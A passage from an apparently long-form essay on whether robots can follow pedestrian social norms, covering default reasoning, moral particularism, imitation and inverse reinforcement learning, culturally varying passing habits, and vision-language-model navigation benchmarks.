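- **The relevant facts.** McCarthy says that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all of them into account. If nobody has told the robot that people sometimes stand guard over wet concrete, it will conclude that the way is clear.
- **A vocabulary.** The results depend on which predicates the engineer chose. A robot with words for "standing" and "moving" but none for "posing" can't even make the wrong assumption about photographs.
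- **A sense of when to assume.** McCarthy expected programs to need special heuristics, different for each domain, for deciding which assumptions to make and when to take them back.

Circumscription also can't determine which of several explanations is correct. Given only that A is a block or B is a block, it implies that one of them is the only block, but not which one. Similarly, a robot given only that a queue or a photograph is in its way can infer that there is a single obstacle. That is enough to keep it from passing in front of the woman, but not to determine whether the space behind her is empty pavement or the rest of the queue.

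The right assumption can also depend on the decision. In McCarthy's example, someone who might meet a train should avoid walking across the tracks. But if they are trying to catch that train, they shouldn't conclude that it has already arrived, or they will give up, thinking they are too late. Similarly, a car should be ready to brake because the woman might step into the road, but it shouldn't conclude that she will and stop forever. McCarthy admitted that circumscription doesn't deal with possibility directly and might not handle such cases satisfactorily.

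Engineers today would more likely use probabilities, say 40% queueing, 30% crossing, 20% posing and 10% lost. McCarthy also objected to this, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of the strange ones, so they usually never list the possibilities that would need probabilities. The four percentages above already add up to 100 and leave nothing for the wet concrete. An engineer can and should reserve 5% for "something else", but then has to decide how the robot should respond to that possibility.

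Default reasoning therefore defeats the argument as stated, because a rule can be usable without listing its exceptions. The robot still lacks the knowledge those exceptions depend on, but the gap is now in its model of the world instead of in the rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of that knowledge an engineer can supply.

### Features that change sides

Aristotle wrote that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that he might be called the forefather of particularism. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone wrote the rules, cases would turn up where applying them mechanically would strike that person as wrong.

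Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons offers one explanation of why norms escape the rules written for them. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or may even be, in words that PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes, "a reason on the other side". For example, if a woman is queueing, standing close behind her shows that you have joined the queue, and a wide gap would invite someone else to step in. If she is lost on an empty street, standing that close is alarming.

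Put as an argument about rules:

1. How a feature counts depends on what other features are present.
2. No finite list covers all the ways in which other features can change how it counts.
3. A usable rule has to be finite.
4. So no usable set of rules gives the right verdict in every case.

The first premise proves little alone, though it gets most of the attention. Let c measure how close the robot stands, let q be 1 in a queue and 0 elsewhere, and let the cost be wc(1 − 2q), where w is a positive weight. Closeness then adds wc to the cost on an empty street and subtracts wc in a queue, so a one-line formula can make the same feature count against an action in one setting and for it in another. Someone can accept holism and still believe in exceptionless principles, provided the principles mention the right conditions. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, and examples can't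 establish it, because an engineer could add each new one to the rule as another condition.

Holism itself is open to doubt. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that aren't ultimate. Perhaps closeness matters only because it frightens people or shows that you have joined the line, and frightening people always counts against an action. Crisp's own example of a reason that always counts the same way is that an action causes suffering to a non-rational being. This may well be right, but it doesn't help an engineer much, because a laser scanner measures how close people are, not whether they are frightened.

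According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism is that good moral judgement doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of principles. Dancy can hold this view without denying that principles exist. On this view, they are "at best crutches" for people who lack moral sensitivity. An engineer could accept all of that and reply that a robot lacks moral sensitivity, so it needs principles.

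Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the most direct attack on uncodifiability in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They grant that new information can reverse a verdict more than once. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that it saved a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. Their argument concerns how anyone learns to do this:

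1. People learn words like "right" from a finite number of cases.
2. They go on to apply them to new cases, and other competent speakers largely agree.
3. If right actions had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, the old cases would give no guidance about the new ones.
4. So there is a pattern, and it is one that finite creatures can pick up.

A child who has seen a few dozen queues can recognise one at a food van in a foreign city, so queues probably have something in common.

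Particularists have tried to resist the third premise. According to the "shapelessness" thesis, the actions that a moral word covers share no natural feature, and people group them together only because those people share certain concerns. On this view, queues are united by people taking turns fairly, and someone with no interest in fairness would see only people standing about. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that this conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of the thesis against that charge. Nate Jackson, in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, sets out the particularist alternative, in which moral reasoning requires sensitivity to the important features of a situation, and education shouldn't centre on knowing and applying rules.

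Even so, people achieve this attunement with finite brains, eyes and ears. The reply explains why the pattern is hard to see from outside, but it seems to concede that there is one. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, gives a different reason to doubt the case for shapelessness. He argues that evaluative words seem impossible to capture in other terms because of general factors that aren't specific to evaluation. If he's right, the difficulty of defining "pushing in" doesn't show that norms are a special case.

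The argument from finite learners supports the existence of a formula only in a very weak sense, because a pattern that a brain can pick up may be too complicated for anyone to write down in a form that other people can read and check. It therefore gives engineers more reason to expect success from machines that learn from examples than from rules written by hand.

This argument is probably stronger for social norms than for the moral judgements it was designed for. A moral truth might conceivably be beyond anyone's ability to judge, but a social norm can't be, because it depends on what people expect of each other. Strangers at a food van could hardly share expectations about cases that followed no pattern they had all learned. Where their expectations differ, as they might over phone orders, no norm covers the case.

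### No complete formula, or none good enough for use?

The claim that no formula is complete is easy to confuse with the claim that none is good enough to use. No formula is complete if, for every set of rules, there is some possible case in which competent people would reject the result. This doesn't imply that every formula is unfit for use, because the case that makes a formula incomplete may never occur on an actual pavement.

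If a robot meets 200 people a day and its rules fail in one encounter out of 10,000, it will fail about once every 50 days. That is tolerable if a failure means spoiling a photograph, but not if it means knocking someone into the road. None of the four arguments includes a failure rate, so none can establish the weaker claim without measurements.

Unlisted exceptions come closest to supporting the idea that norms escape the rules written for them, since exceptions can be rare individually but common together. If there are 1,000 kinds of exception, and each occurs independently in one encounter out of 10,000, then about 9.5% of encounters involve at least one. If an engineer deals with 900 of them, the rest still affect about 1% of encounters, or two a day for this robot. But if a dozen kinds cause nearly all the trouble, a short list would be enough. Someone could find out which is closer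 to the truth by counting exceptions on pavements. Open texture matters less for everyday use because cases like the gigantic cat are rare, though new habits such as ordering by phone can make an unusual case a daily one.

People have no complete formula either. According to Burns, Sacks accepted the et cetera problem and chose to study the practices people use to deal with it on the spot. Gregg cites Don Zimmerman's finding that people will suspend a rule to keep things running normally, without thinking that they have gone against its intent. On the pavement, someone who can't tell what the woman is doing slows down, looks for the friend with the camera, or asks, "Are you in the queue?" That question is familiar because people often can't tell. A robot that could ask it and act on the answer would depend much less on its formula, but if it asked everyone standing still, people would soon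 react like Garfinkel's woman with the flat tyre.

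## Can the norms be learned from how people move?

People pick up norms from a limited number of examples, so a machine might too. Researchers have trained machines by having them copy recorded behaviour, infer what the recorded people were trading off, or practise in a simulator that rewards them for following a norm.

### Copying demonstrations

Behaviour cloning treats a demonstration as a list of pairs (s, a), where s is what the robot sensed at some moment and a is what the human driver did next. A neural network π takes in s and returns an action. Training adjusts the network to reduce

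Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²,

the sum of the squared gaps between its actions and the driver's.

Karnan and colleagues trained a network on the recordings they had made in Austin. From two seconds of laser scans and motion data, along with the route proposed by the standard planner move_base, it predicted the path and joystick commands of the person driving the robot. On recordings it had not seen, its paths were about a fifth as far from the driver's as move_base's were, by Hausdorff distance (0.26 against 1.25). Fourteen people then met a robot indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. They rated the network 4.39 out of 5 for social compliance and move_base 2.86. These were simple encounters, and Raj and colleagues later found that such a network did much worse on new scenes.

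Copying also goes wrong when drivers disagree. Suppose half of them pass a standing person 1 m to the left and half pass 1 m to the right, and nothing in the scene tells the network which driver it is copying. If it steers to a point x metres to the right of the person, its average error is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1,

which is lowest at x = 0. The network that best fits these considerate drivers heads straight for the person.

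The drivers in Austin differed enough that a classifier could tell two of them apart about three times in four. Karnan and colleagues conclude that there is more than one compliant way to drive through a scene. This is surely true, but the classifier is fairly weak evidence for it. The team trained it on twelve drives and tested it on four. Its inputs also included joystick and motion readings, so it may have told the drivers apart by how they handled the joystick rather than by when they chose to yield.

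### Inferring what people trade off

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the penalties that explain people's behaviour. In the bus shelter example, the norm depended entirely on k, the penalty for each 0.1 m of missing clearance. The arithmetic did not determine the value of k, but recordings of how people move might.

The difficulty is that any set of recordings fits many sets of costs. If every cost is zero, for instance, all paths are equally good and whatever people did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by modelling people as choosing partly at random, with better paths more likely. The probability of a path ζ is

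P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) lists the path's features, such as seconds of delay and metres of intrusion, and θ gives the weight of each feature. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all the available paths, so the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions would reproduce the average features in the recordings. This one has the greatest entropy, which means that it assumes no preferences beyond those the averages require.

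Suppose, with invented numbers, that people can either walk past a stranger 0.2 m too close or take a detour of 3 seconds. If each second costs 1 point and each 0.1 m of intrusion costs k points, then

P(detour) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻²ᵏ).

If 80% of the people in the recordings take the detour, the odds are 4 to 1. So 2k − 3 = ln 4 = 1.39, and k = 2.19.

With many paths and features, a program has to find the weights in steps. At each step, it compares the average features in the recordings with the averages its current weights would produce, then changes the weights to reduce the difference. Starting from k = 1, it predicts that 27% of people will take the detour and that the average intrusion will be 0.15 m. The recorded average is 0.04 m, so the program raises k until the predicted average matches.

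I assumed a penalty of 1 point per second, though. If the program also has to find that penalty, w, the recordings show only that 2k − 3w = 1.39, which w = 2 and k = 3.69 fit just as well as w = 1 and k = 2.19. The program needs recordings from a second place where the choice is different. Suppose the detour there takes 6 seconds and 40% of people take it. Then 2k − 6w = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the two equations together give w = 0.60 and k = 1.59. These people accept about 2.7 seconds of delay to give a stranger another 0.1 m. The threshold at the bus shelter was 3 seconds, so a robot with their weights would pass the pushchair.

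*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) applies the formula to pedestrians and says the maximum-entropy principle ensures a unique solution. The principle does give a single distribution over paths, but the weights are unique only if the recorded choices vary enough. The method also can't find a weight for a feature that nobody listed. If people made the detour because the stranger was taking a photograph, that effect is included in k, and the robot then gives everyone extra room.

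Early tests modelled drivers' choice of route rather than how people behave around each other. Ziebart and colleagues used data from more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each road by its type, speed, lanes and turns. Their model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.38% for a model that picked the fastest route. Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues later applied inverse reinforcement learning to robots among pedestrians, using about an hour of recordings. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes successors that replace the weighted sum with a neural network. These models can count closeness to other people against a path on an empty street but in its favour in a queue. However, an engineer can no longer read off k and check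 whether it is reasonable.

### Rewarding a robot for keeping a norm

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) doubted that matching people's paths would work well, because the paths vary from person to person and even from one run to the next. They thought it easier to specify what a robot should not do. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually favours those that earn more reward.

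Their simulated agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly and lost some for colliding or coming too close. They all followed the same policy and developed conventions without being given a rule about sides. In one version, pairs of agents favoured passing on the right in 90% of cases, but they also preferred to overtake on the right, which mixes the two systems that people use. In an older version, two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The habits that emerged depended largely on the network's starting values and the random training cases. This fits Lewis's view of conventions as arbitrary solutions, and a robot trained only in simulation may therefore learn a convention that no human population uses.

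Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the reward:

R_norm = q if the situation is in S, and 0 otherwise,

where q is negative. For passing on the right, S covers situations in which another agent is 1 to 4 m ahead, up to 2 m to the right, and heading roughly the opposite way, while the robot is still more than 3 m from its goal. A robot in that position is about to pass on the left. To avoid the penalty, it has to learn to move over in time.

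The boundaries of S did not need to be exact. When the researchers shrank the penalised areas by 30%, training took 1,250 rounds instead of 700 but produced much the same behaviour. Areas that were too large could stop the training from settling. The program also had to be trained on mirror images of its own runs, because without them it could still be passing on the wrong side after 2,000 rounds.

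With two agents, the right-handed policy kept to its norm in 98% of passes, 85% of crossings and 83% of overtakings. With four agents, the figures were 88%, 71% and 70%. The policy breaks the norm when keeping it would take too long, and the size of q controls that trade-off. In the two-agent tests, agents with a norm took about 0.3 seconds longer per trip than they would have by driving straight to the goal, compared with 0.25 seconds longer for the older version without a norm. The team also ran the policy on a vehicle moving at 1.2 m/s through a busy university building. On average, ten people a minute came within 2 m of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. The researchers judged that it generally respected the norms, but they did not collect ratings from the people it passed.

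That work is now nearly a decade old. Reinforcement learning is still popular, and *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) surveys its use, but newer systems represent crowds as graphs, or use transformers, diffusion models or vision-language models. It's less clear whether they perform better. Schaible and colleagues tested ten existing planners in 500 simulated crowd scenes. The 2017 planner that Chen and colleagues had built on reached its goal in 97% of them, while six later learned planners did so in 81% to 96%. Some of the later planners were at a disadvantage because they had trained on robots that can move in any direction, and the test restricted movement more tightly.

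Chen and colleagues specified the rule that people pass on the right, and the robot learned how to follow it smoothly. However well such a robot performs, it has not learned the rule itself from people.

### Habits that change from place to place

Recordings can supply that missing fact, but only for the place where they were made. Karnan and colleagues warn that their data come from a single city and may carry regional biases, such as keeping to the right.

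To widen the range, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, gathered data at eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore. The dataset contains 29.35 hours from robots that people steered through crowds and 43.5 hours from overhead cameras, with about 72,000 pedestrian trajectories. The paper reports seven robot bodies in one passage and five in another. The robots include robot dogs, a rover and a suitcase-shaped robot that its operator guides by the handle.

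In the United States and Germany, people mostly passed each other on the right. In Japan and Singapore, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the preference was weaker in narrow corridors. A robot that learned to keep left in Singapore would therefore have a good rule for a plaza, but the rule might not work well in a narrow corridor. People also left each other less room at the sides in corridors than in open areas. In open areas, the room they left in front was similar across the sites.

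It is hard to tell how much of this is due to culture. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, where visitors stroll. Germany and Singapore had only one site each, so what looks like a difference between countries may be due to the buildings. The robots also varied by site, so if people in Singapore reacted unusually, the reason might be the local culture or the 40 cm robot dog that the team used there.

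The data suggest that a model trained on one set of pedestrians can be less accurate on another. Marpally and colleagues trained a recent path-prediction program on older, much smaller datasets and scored the best of its 20 predictions. Its average error was 0.21 m on the older data and 0.54 m on the people who were moving in the new data.

An operator who has to deploy one robot in several places may prefer adjustable settings to a single learned style. The planner by Schaible and colleagues has settings for personal space and yielding, and two more for the side it passes on and its deference to groups. Each runs from −1 to 1. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from a random path and removes the noise in steps until a plausible path is left. Different random starts can end on the left or on the right, so it need not average the two as the cloned driver did. At each step it estimates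 the noise once from the scene c alone, and once more for each active setting sᵢ, and combines the estimates:

ε = ε(c) + Σ wᵢ [ε(c, sᵢ) − ε(c)].

Each bracket is the difference that one setting makes, and wᵢ is how strongly to apply it.

In 500 simulated scenes, moving the side setting from one end to the other changed the robot's preference from strongly right (0.76, where 1 means always) to strongly left (0.71). Raising deference to groups from its lowest to its highest value cut the share of time the robot spent between people walking together from 20% to 7.5%. The settings weaken each other when combined. With all four at the maximum, the preference for the right fell to 0.41, perhaps because the settings share a fixed total weight.

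The diffusion model did not learn these manners from watching people either. It imitated demonstrations that Schaible and colleagues generated with a planner, which minimised hand-written penalties for closeness, cutting in front of people, splitting groups and so on. The simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot, and the researchers report no ratings by real pedestrians. They point out that recordings of people could replace the planner, but someone would first have to label how deferential the behaviour in each recording was.

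### What people do and what they ought to do

Even perfect recordings from the right street leave an objection to the whole approach:

1. A recording shows what people did.
2. A machine that learns only from recordings succeeds when it behaves as those people did.
3. A norm concerns what people ought to do.
4. People sometimes do what they ought not to do, and nothing in a recording marks those moments.
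5. So a machine can learn perfectly and still break the norm.

One could dispute the third premise for social norms. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm only while they expect others to follow it. If everyone on a street has stopped waiting at narrow gaps and nobody expects it any more, a robot that stops waiting makes no mistake. But a camera doesn't record what people expect of each other. The premise is harder to dispute for laws, which stay in force even when people ignore them.

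From October 2020, Tesla's driver-assistance software had a feature that let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. Seven conditions had to be met first, according to The Driven (2022). Claims Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk's defence that there were "no safety issues", since the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Tesla decided to disable the feature after meeting twice in January 2022 with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) records. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported another recall, of 362,758 vehicles. The regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop.

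The rolling stop shows that a regulator will hold a machine to the written rule even where many human drivers ignore it. That behavior was designed rather than learned from drivers, but a system trained on those drivers could acquire it without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a full stop takes 2 seconds longer than a rolling one, each second subtracts 1 point, and 10% of recorded drivers stop fully. With the maximum-entropy formula, the value v of a full stop satisfies v − 2 = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, so v = −0.2. The program therefore assigns no positive value to stopping, although many of the drivers who rolled through might admit that they should have stopped.

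Human driving can also reflect racial bias, which can't be defended as a norm of the road in the way rolling stops might be. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015), Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins tested how drivers responded to three Black and three white men at a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. About twice as many cars passed the Black men before one yielded, and they waited 32% longer than the white men. This was a small experiment in one city, but if drivers elsewhere behave similarly, a car that copies them faithfully from camera images will yield less readily to Black pedestrians and still score well on any test that compares it with human drivers. Withholding skin colour from the program may not prevent this, because other inputs, such as the neighbourhood, can stand in for it.

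### Choosing better evidence

An engineer can answer part of the objection by choosing whom to record. The drivers in Austin were supposed to drive considerately, and people preferred the network that copied them to a planner with no social rules. That comparison doesn't show that choosing considerate drivers helped, because nobody trained a second network on careless ones. Whoever chooses the drivers must already have a view of what good driving is, so the norm comes partly from that person. Careful selection also won't remove a bias that considerate people share without noticing.

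Collecting judgements gets closer to the norm. The engineer shows people two recorded passes, A and B, asks which was more appropriate, and fits a score R so that

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

This is the formula from inverse reinforcement learning with two paths, but the data are now people's answers about what the robot should do, which can differ from what people do themselves. For example, most drivers who roll through stop signs could still say that stopping was right.

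The evidence for this approach is encouraging but indirect. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024), a robot learned an operator's ranking of surfaces, such as pavement over grass over bushes, and completed a 3-mile outdoor trail with only two manual interventions. But it had to satisfy only one operator, and people on a pavement may disagree about whether a robot passed them appropriately. Zhou's appropriateness ratings came from people who met a robot, and a model predicted them moderately well. In the crowd simulations by Schaible and colleagues, a planner that used preference learning had the lowest success rate, 81%. This result is weak evidence about the approach, because the planner was one of those at a disadvantage in the test, which measured collisions and distances rather than people's approval.

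A third source of evidence is how people react when someone breaks a norm. Children learn about queues partly by watching and partly by being told off. A glare or an apology shows when a norm was broken, which a plain recording of movement doesn't mark. At the two Japanese sites, Marpally and colleagues had the operators of the suitcase robots press a button whenever they said "Excuse me". The operators said it when they thought they had disturbed someone, often when nobody was close to the robot. They had made people change course from a distance, or had passed between people and what they were looking at. Measuring only how close the robot came to people would have missed these breaches.

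Apologies are still imperfect labels. In Singapore and Spain, where operators steered from further away and the robot spoke through a loudspeaker, they used "Excuse me" much more often, frequently to ask for room, and such a request may not follow any breach of a norm. Marpally and colleagues tested navigation and prediction programs on their data, but not a program that learns norms from the apologies. Sanctions can also be biased, if people glare sooner at some strangers than at others.

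### People among themselves and people with robots

Even recordings of only exemplary behaviour would mostly show how people treat each other, and people may want something different from a machine. Someone who gives way today can expect others to give way to her tomorrow. A robot has no stake in this exchange and usually loses little by waiting, so people might reasonably expect it to yield more than its share. The few people with pushchairs in the Amsterdam study seemed to expect this.

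People may also want robots to follow norms more strictly than people do. Schaible and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred robots to follow explicit, predictable conventions, and felt safer when they did. A robot that kept strictly to the right of an empty hallway would be easy to anticipate, even though a person doing the same would look odd.

A robot's body also affects what it has to do. Operators of the 40 cm robot dog in Singapore played the announcement "Attention, Robot Here" in a wider range of conditions than operators of the 1.33 m robot in Spain did, probably because people overlooked the smaller machine. Walkers rarely need to announce themselves, so recordings of them contain little evidence of when a robot should.

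Recordings of robots avoid some of these problems, as long as people think they are dealing with a robot. In Austin, the driver walked close behind the robot. At the Japanese sites, the operator held the suitcase by its handle, and Marpally and colleagues found that pedestrians responded mainly to the operator.

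## Can vision-language models recognise which norm applies?

Recordings of movement don't show what people think they ought to do, but people often write about it, explaining, for example, that you shouldn't walk between a photographer and the people posing. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, has trained on a great deal of such writing. The proposal is to show the model what the robot's camera sees, have it name the appropriate behaviour, and leave the driving to a conventional planner.

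A vision-language model could supply terms that hand-written rules lack, because its vocabulary covers nearly everything people do on a pavement. It must still apply the right term to each situation as it happens.

Robots still need a planner because vision-language models are slow and imprecise. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, divide the work into three parts. The model interprets the scene, the planner finds a trajectory the robot can carry out, and a "bridge" turns the model's answer into something the planner can use, such as a goal, a cost weight or a hard constraint. A model takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer, but the robot has to update its movements about ten times a second, so the planner reuses the last answer until a new one arrives. In an early system, *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024), GPT-4V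 named the robot's best immediate action in about three seconds, and the planner added a term for that action to its costs.

### From camera image to wheel command

Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, describe a more recent system, which they ran on a robot dog with wheels. It works as follows:

1. The robot takes a colour image and a laser scan.
2. One program lists what is in the image, such as "person", "backpack" or "grass", and another draws a box round each object.
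3. The robot finds the laser points inside each box to get the object's position, and compares successive positions to estimate its velocity.
4. The vision-language model receives the recent images and the list of objects. It picks out the ground the robot may drive on, drops objects that don't matter, and gives each of the rest a score from 1 (watch it) to 5 (immediate danger). Someone walking the same way as the robot can get −1, because following them may reveal unwritten rules, such as which side to keep to.
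5. The scores go into a costmap.
6. A program shifts the planned path step by step towards lower cost, and a controller drives the wheels along it.

The cost of a point p on the map is

C(p) = λ₁C_goal(p) + λ₂C_obstacle(p) + λ₃ Σ sⱼGⱼ(p) + C_ground(p),

where sⱼ is the score of object j, Gⱼ is an elliptical Gaussian around it whose shape depends on its velocity, and the λs are fixed weights. If the model raises someone's score from 3 to 5, coming close to them costs two-thirds more.

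On the robot, the model (GPT-5.4 Nano) took four seconds per answer on average. If the robot and a pushchair start 10 m apart and the gap shrinks by 2 m every second, they are 2 m apart when the answer arrives. Until then, the pushchair has the default score of 3. For emergencies, a much faster check detects laser points in the robot's immediate path that don't belong to any known object, and adds a large penalty there. The robot can therefore brake for a runner without waiting for the model.

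Converting the model's output into a cost around each person can lose information. Suppose the model correctly recognises that a woman on the pavement is posing for a photograph. It can raise her score, but because she is standing still, her Gaussian doesn't show where the camera is. The higher score pushes the robot away from her both in front and behind. To keep the robot out of the picture, the engineer would have to add a cost along the line between her and the photographer, which the published formula doesn't include.

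Liao and colleagues tested the system six times in a crowded 150 m campus corridor. Their supervisor never had to intervene, and the robot took 278 seconds on average. A standard planner with no social knowledge took 392 seconds and needed two interventions. Another system, which used the same vision-language model to choose among ready-made paths, took 518 seconds and needed 21 interventions. How engineers connect the model to the planner evidently matters a great deal. However, six runs in one corridor is a small sample, and these measures don't show whether the people there found the robot's behaviour appropriate.

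### Choosing the right action in a video

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, tested the models' judgement without a robot. They showed the models short videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view and asked what the wearer should do next. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with staying safe. The answer marked correct is to get to dry ground first.

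For each clip, a model wrote one suitable action and three wrong ones, each with a justification. It produced the wrong ones by changing details of the situation, so each would be plausible in a slightly different scene. The fifth option was "None". The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video. Two people then checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled the checkers' disagreements. This left 1,853 questions from 1,077 videos.

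People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and GPT-4o scored 39.8%. Always picking the same option would score 25.3%. On a smaller, verified set of 200 questions, Rezaei and colleagues report a best score of 58%. Nobody seems to have published a comparable score for a 2026 model, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

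The answers marked as correct are also open to dispute. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review these answers, and the reviewers often disagreed with them because they gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a lawn-mowing scene, for instance, the action marked as correct was about tidying up later, not the immediate hazard. Some of the answers counted as model errors may therefore have been reasonable.

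Li and colleagues built a test without a menu of options. A model watches a clip, proposes several reasonable actions, and links each to reasons and visible facts. Its score is

R = (Q_A · Q_F · Q_S)^(1/3),

where Q_A measures how well its actions match those that human annotators listed, Q_F does the same for the facts, and Q_S measures whether it attached the right facts and reasons to each action. A model with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.62, below the ordinary average of 0.7, so good actions can't fully make up for bad reasons. The 12 models tested often found plausible actions and relevant facts, but missed other reasonable actions or linked an action to the wrong support. GPT-5.4, which the researchers considered as an annotator, scored 0.55 against the human annotations.

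### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

A vision-language model can explain queueing at length and still fail to recognise that three people beside a food van are a queue. It knows the norm in the sense that it can state it, or follow it once someone has named it. To recognise that the norm applies, it also has to pick out the signs of a queue from everything else in the scene.

*NormGym* (2026) gives the clearest measure of the difference. Its agents have to complete a task while keeping to norms about access, procedure, coordination and the allocation of resources. The ranges cover two settings of the test:

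| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and kept the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96–97% | 51–55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–86% | 41–44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88–90% | 17–24% |
| Language model that already knew the norm | 97–100% | 89–91% |
| People | 100% | 88% |

These are recent, capable models, and they rarely failed at the task itself. When given the norm, a language model did about as well as people, so most of the difficulty seems to be working out which norm applies. The norms in this test cover much more than movement, so the percentages don't apply directly to movement on a pavement.

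The errors models make on EgoNormia are consistent with this. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of them to reasoning about norms and under 25% to misperceiving the video. Giving GPT-4o five solved examples from similar situations raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random examples raised it only to 41.3%. GPT-4o could apparently apply a norm when a similar example prompted it to.

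It's less clear whether the images themselves cause the trouble. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o judged cases involving five norms with 98.75% accuracy from text and 92.5% from images, and the other four models also did better with text. In EgoNormia, however, GPT-4o scored only 21% when it got a description written by another model instead of the video. The results probably differ because text helps when its author has already picked out the facts that matter, which is much of the work of recognising a norm.

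Models can also confuse whose action they are being asked about. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an answer option describing something that happens in the video to 543 of the EgoNormia questions. Models often chose this option, and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action did not have this effect. On a pavement, a model with this weakness might see a parent pushing forward into a gap and recommend that the robot push forward too.

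### Judging distance from a picture

Applying norms of personal space requires judging distance, which small models do poorly. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, labelled each of 1,243 images from a robot's camera with one of four danger levels based on Hall's zones. They tested three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and SmolVLM2.

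Averaged over three prompts, the models had weighted F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.24, while random guessing scored 0.25. For each danger level, F1 combines the share of a model's answers at that level that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The weighting counts common levels more. Extra training on 200 images barely helped. The models' average accuracy was at most 30%, lower than the 33% a program would get by always answering "moderate".

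Qwen found about 40% of the high-danger scenes, compared with under 7% for the other two models. One combination of prompt and training raised this to 79%, but produced so many false alarms that a robot relying on it would keep stopping unnecessarily.

The models also had to draw a box around the relevant person. The boxes overlapped the true position about equally well whether the model's danger label was right (0.204, where 1 is a perfect match) or wrong (0.215), so a correct label was no sign that the model had located the right person. Rudas and Kuzmenko assigned the reference labels by eye, without measuring distances, so some may be wrong.

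They did not test larger commercial models, and nobody seems to have run any on these images since. The result shows that an engineer shouldn't leave this judgement to a small model, but other models might be able to make it. A robot with a laser scanner hardly needs a model to make this judgement. Liao and colleagues take distances from the scanner and use the model only to check them, with questions such as whether a car looks 20 m away. When they removed this check in a test on recordings, the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's grew only from 0.55 to 0.57 m.

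### Sensitivity to wording

A vision-language model's answer can depend on how the prompt is worded, unlike that of a planner with fixed costs. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) varied the instructions that came with each image. Some told the model to explain its reasoning, and some told it to compete against humans, other AI systems or its own past self.

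On 60 test images, GPT-4o chose the annotated action 38 times when told to explain its reasoning and compete against humans, and 30 times when told only to compete against other AI systems. With no such instruction, it chose the annotated action 33 times. A small model the researchers had trained for the task ranged from 16 to 30. A difference of eight images could partly be chance, but none of these instructions contains information about the pedestrians, so ideally they wouldn't change the robot's behaviour.

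### Several acceptable actions

Xiao and Yamasaki marked an answer wrong if it differed from the single annotated action, although a robot can often either stop or go round without offending anyone. Li and colleagues had two people annotate the same 20 clips. The annotators' agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to choose.

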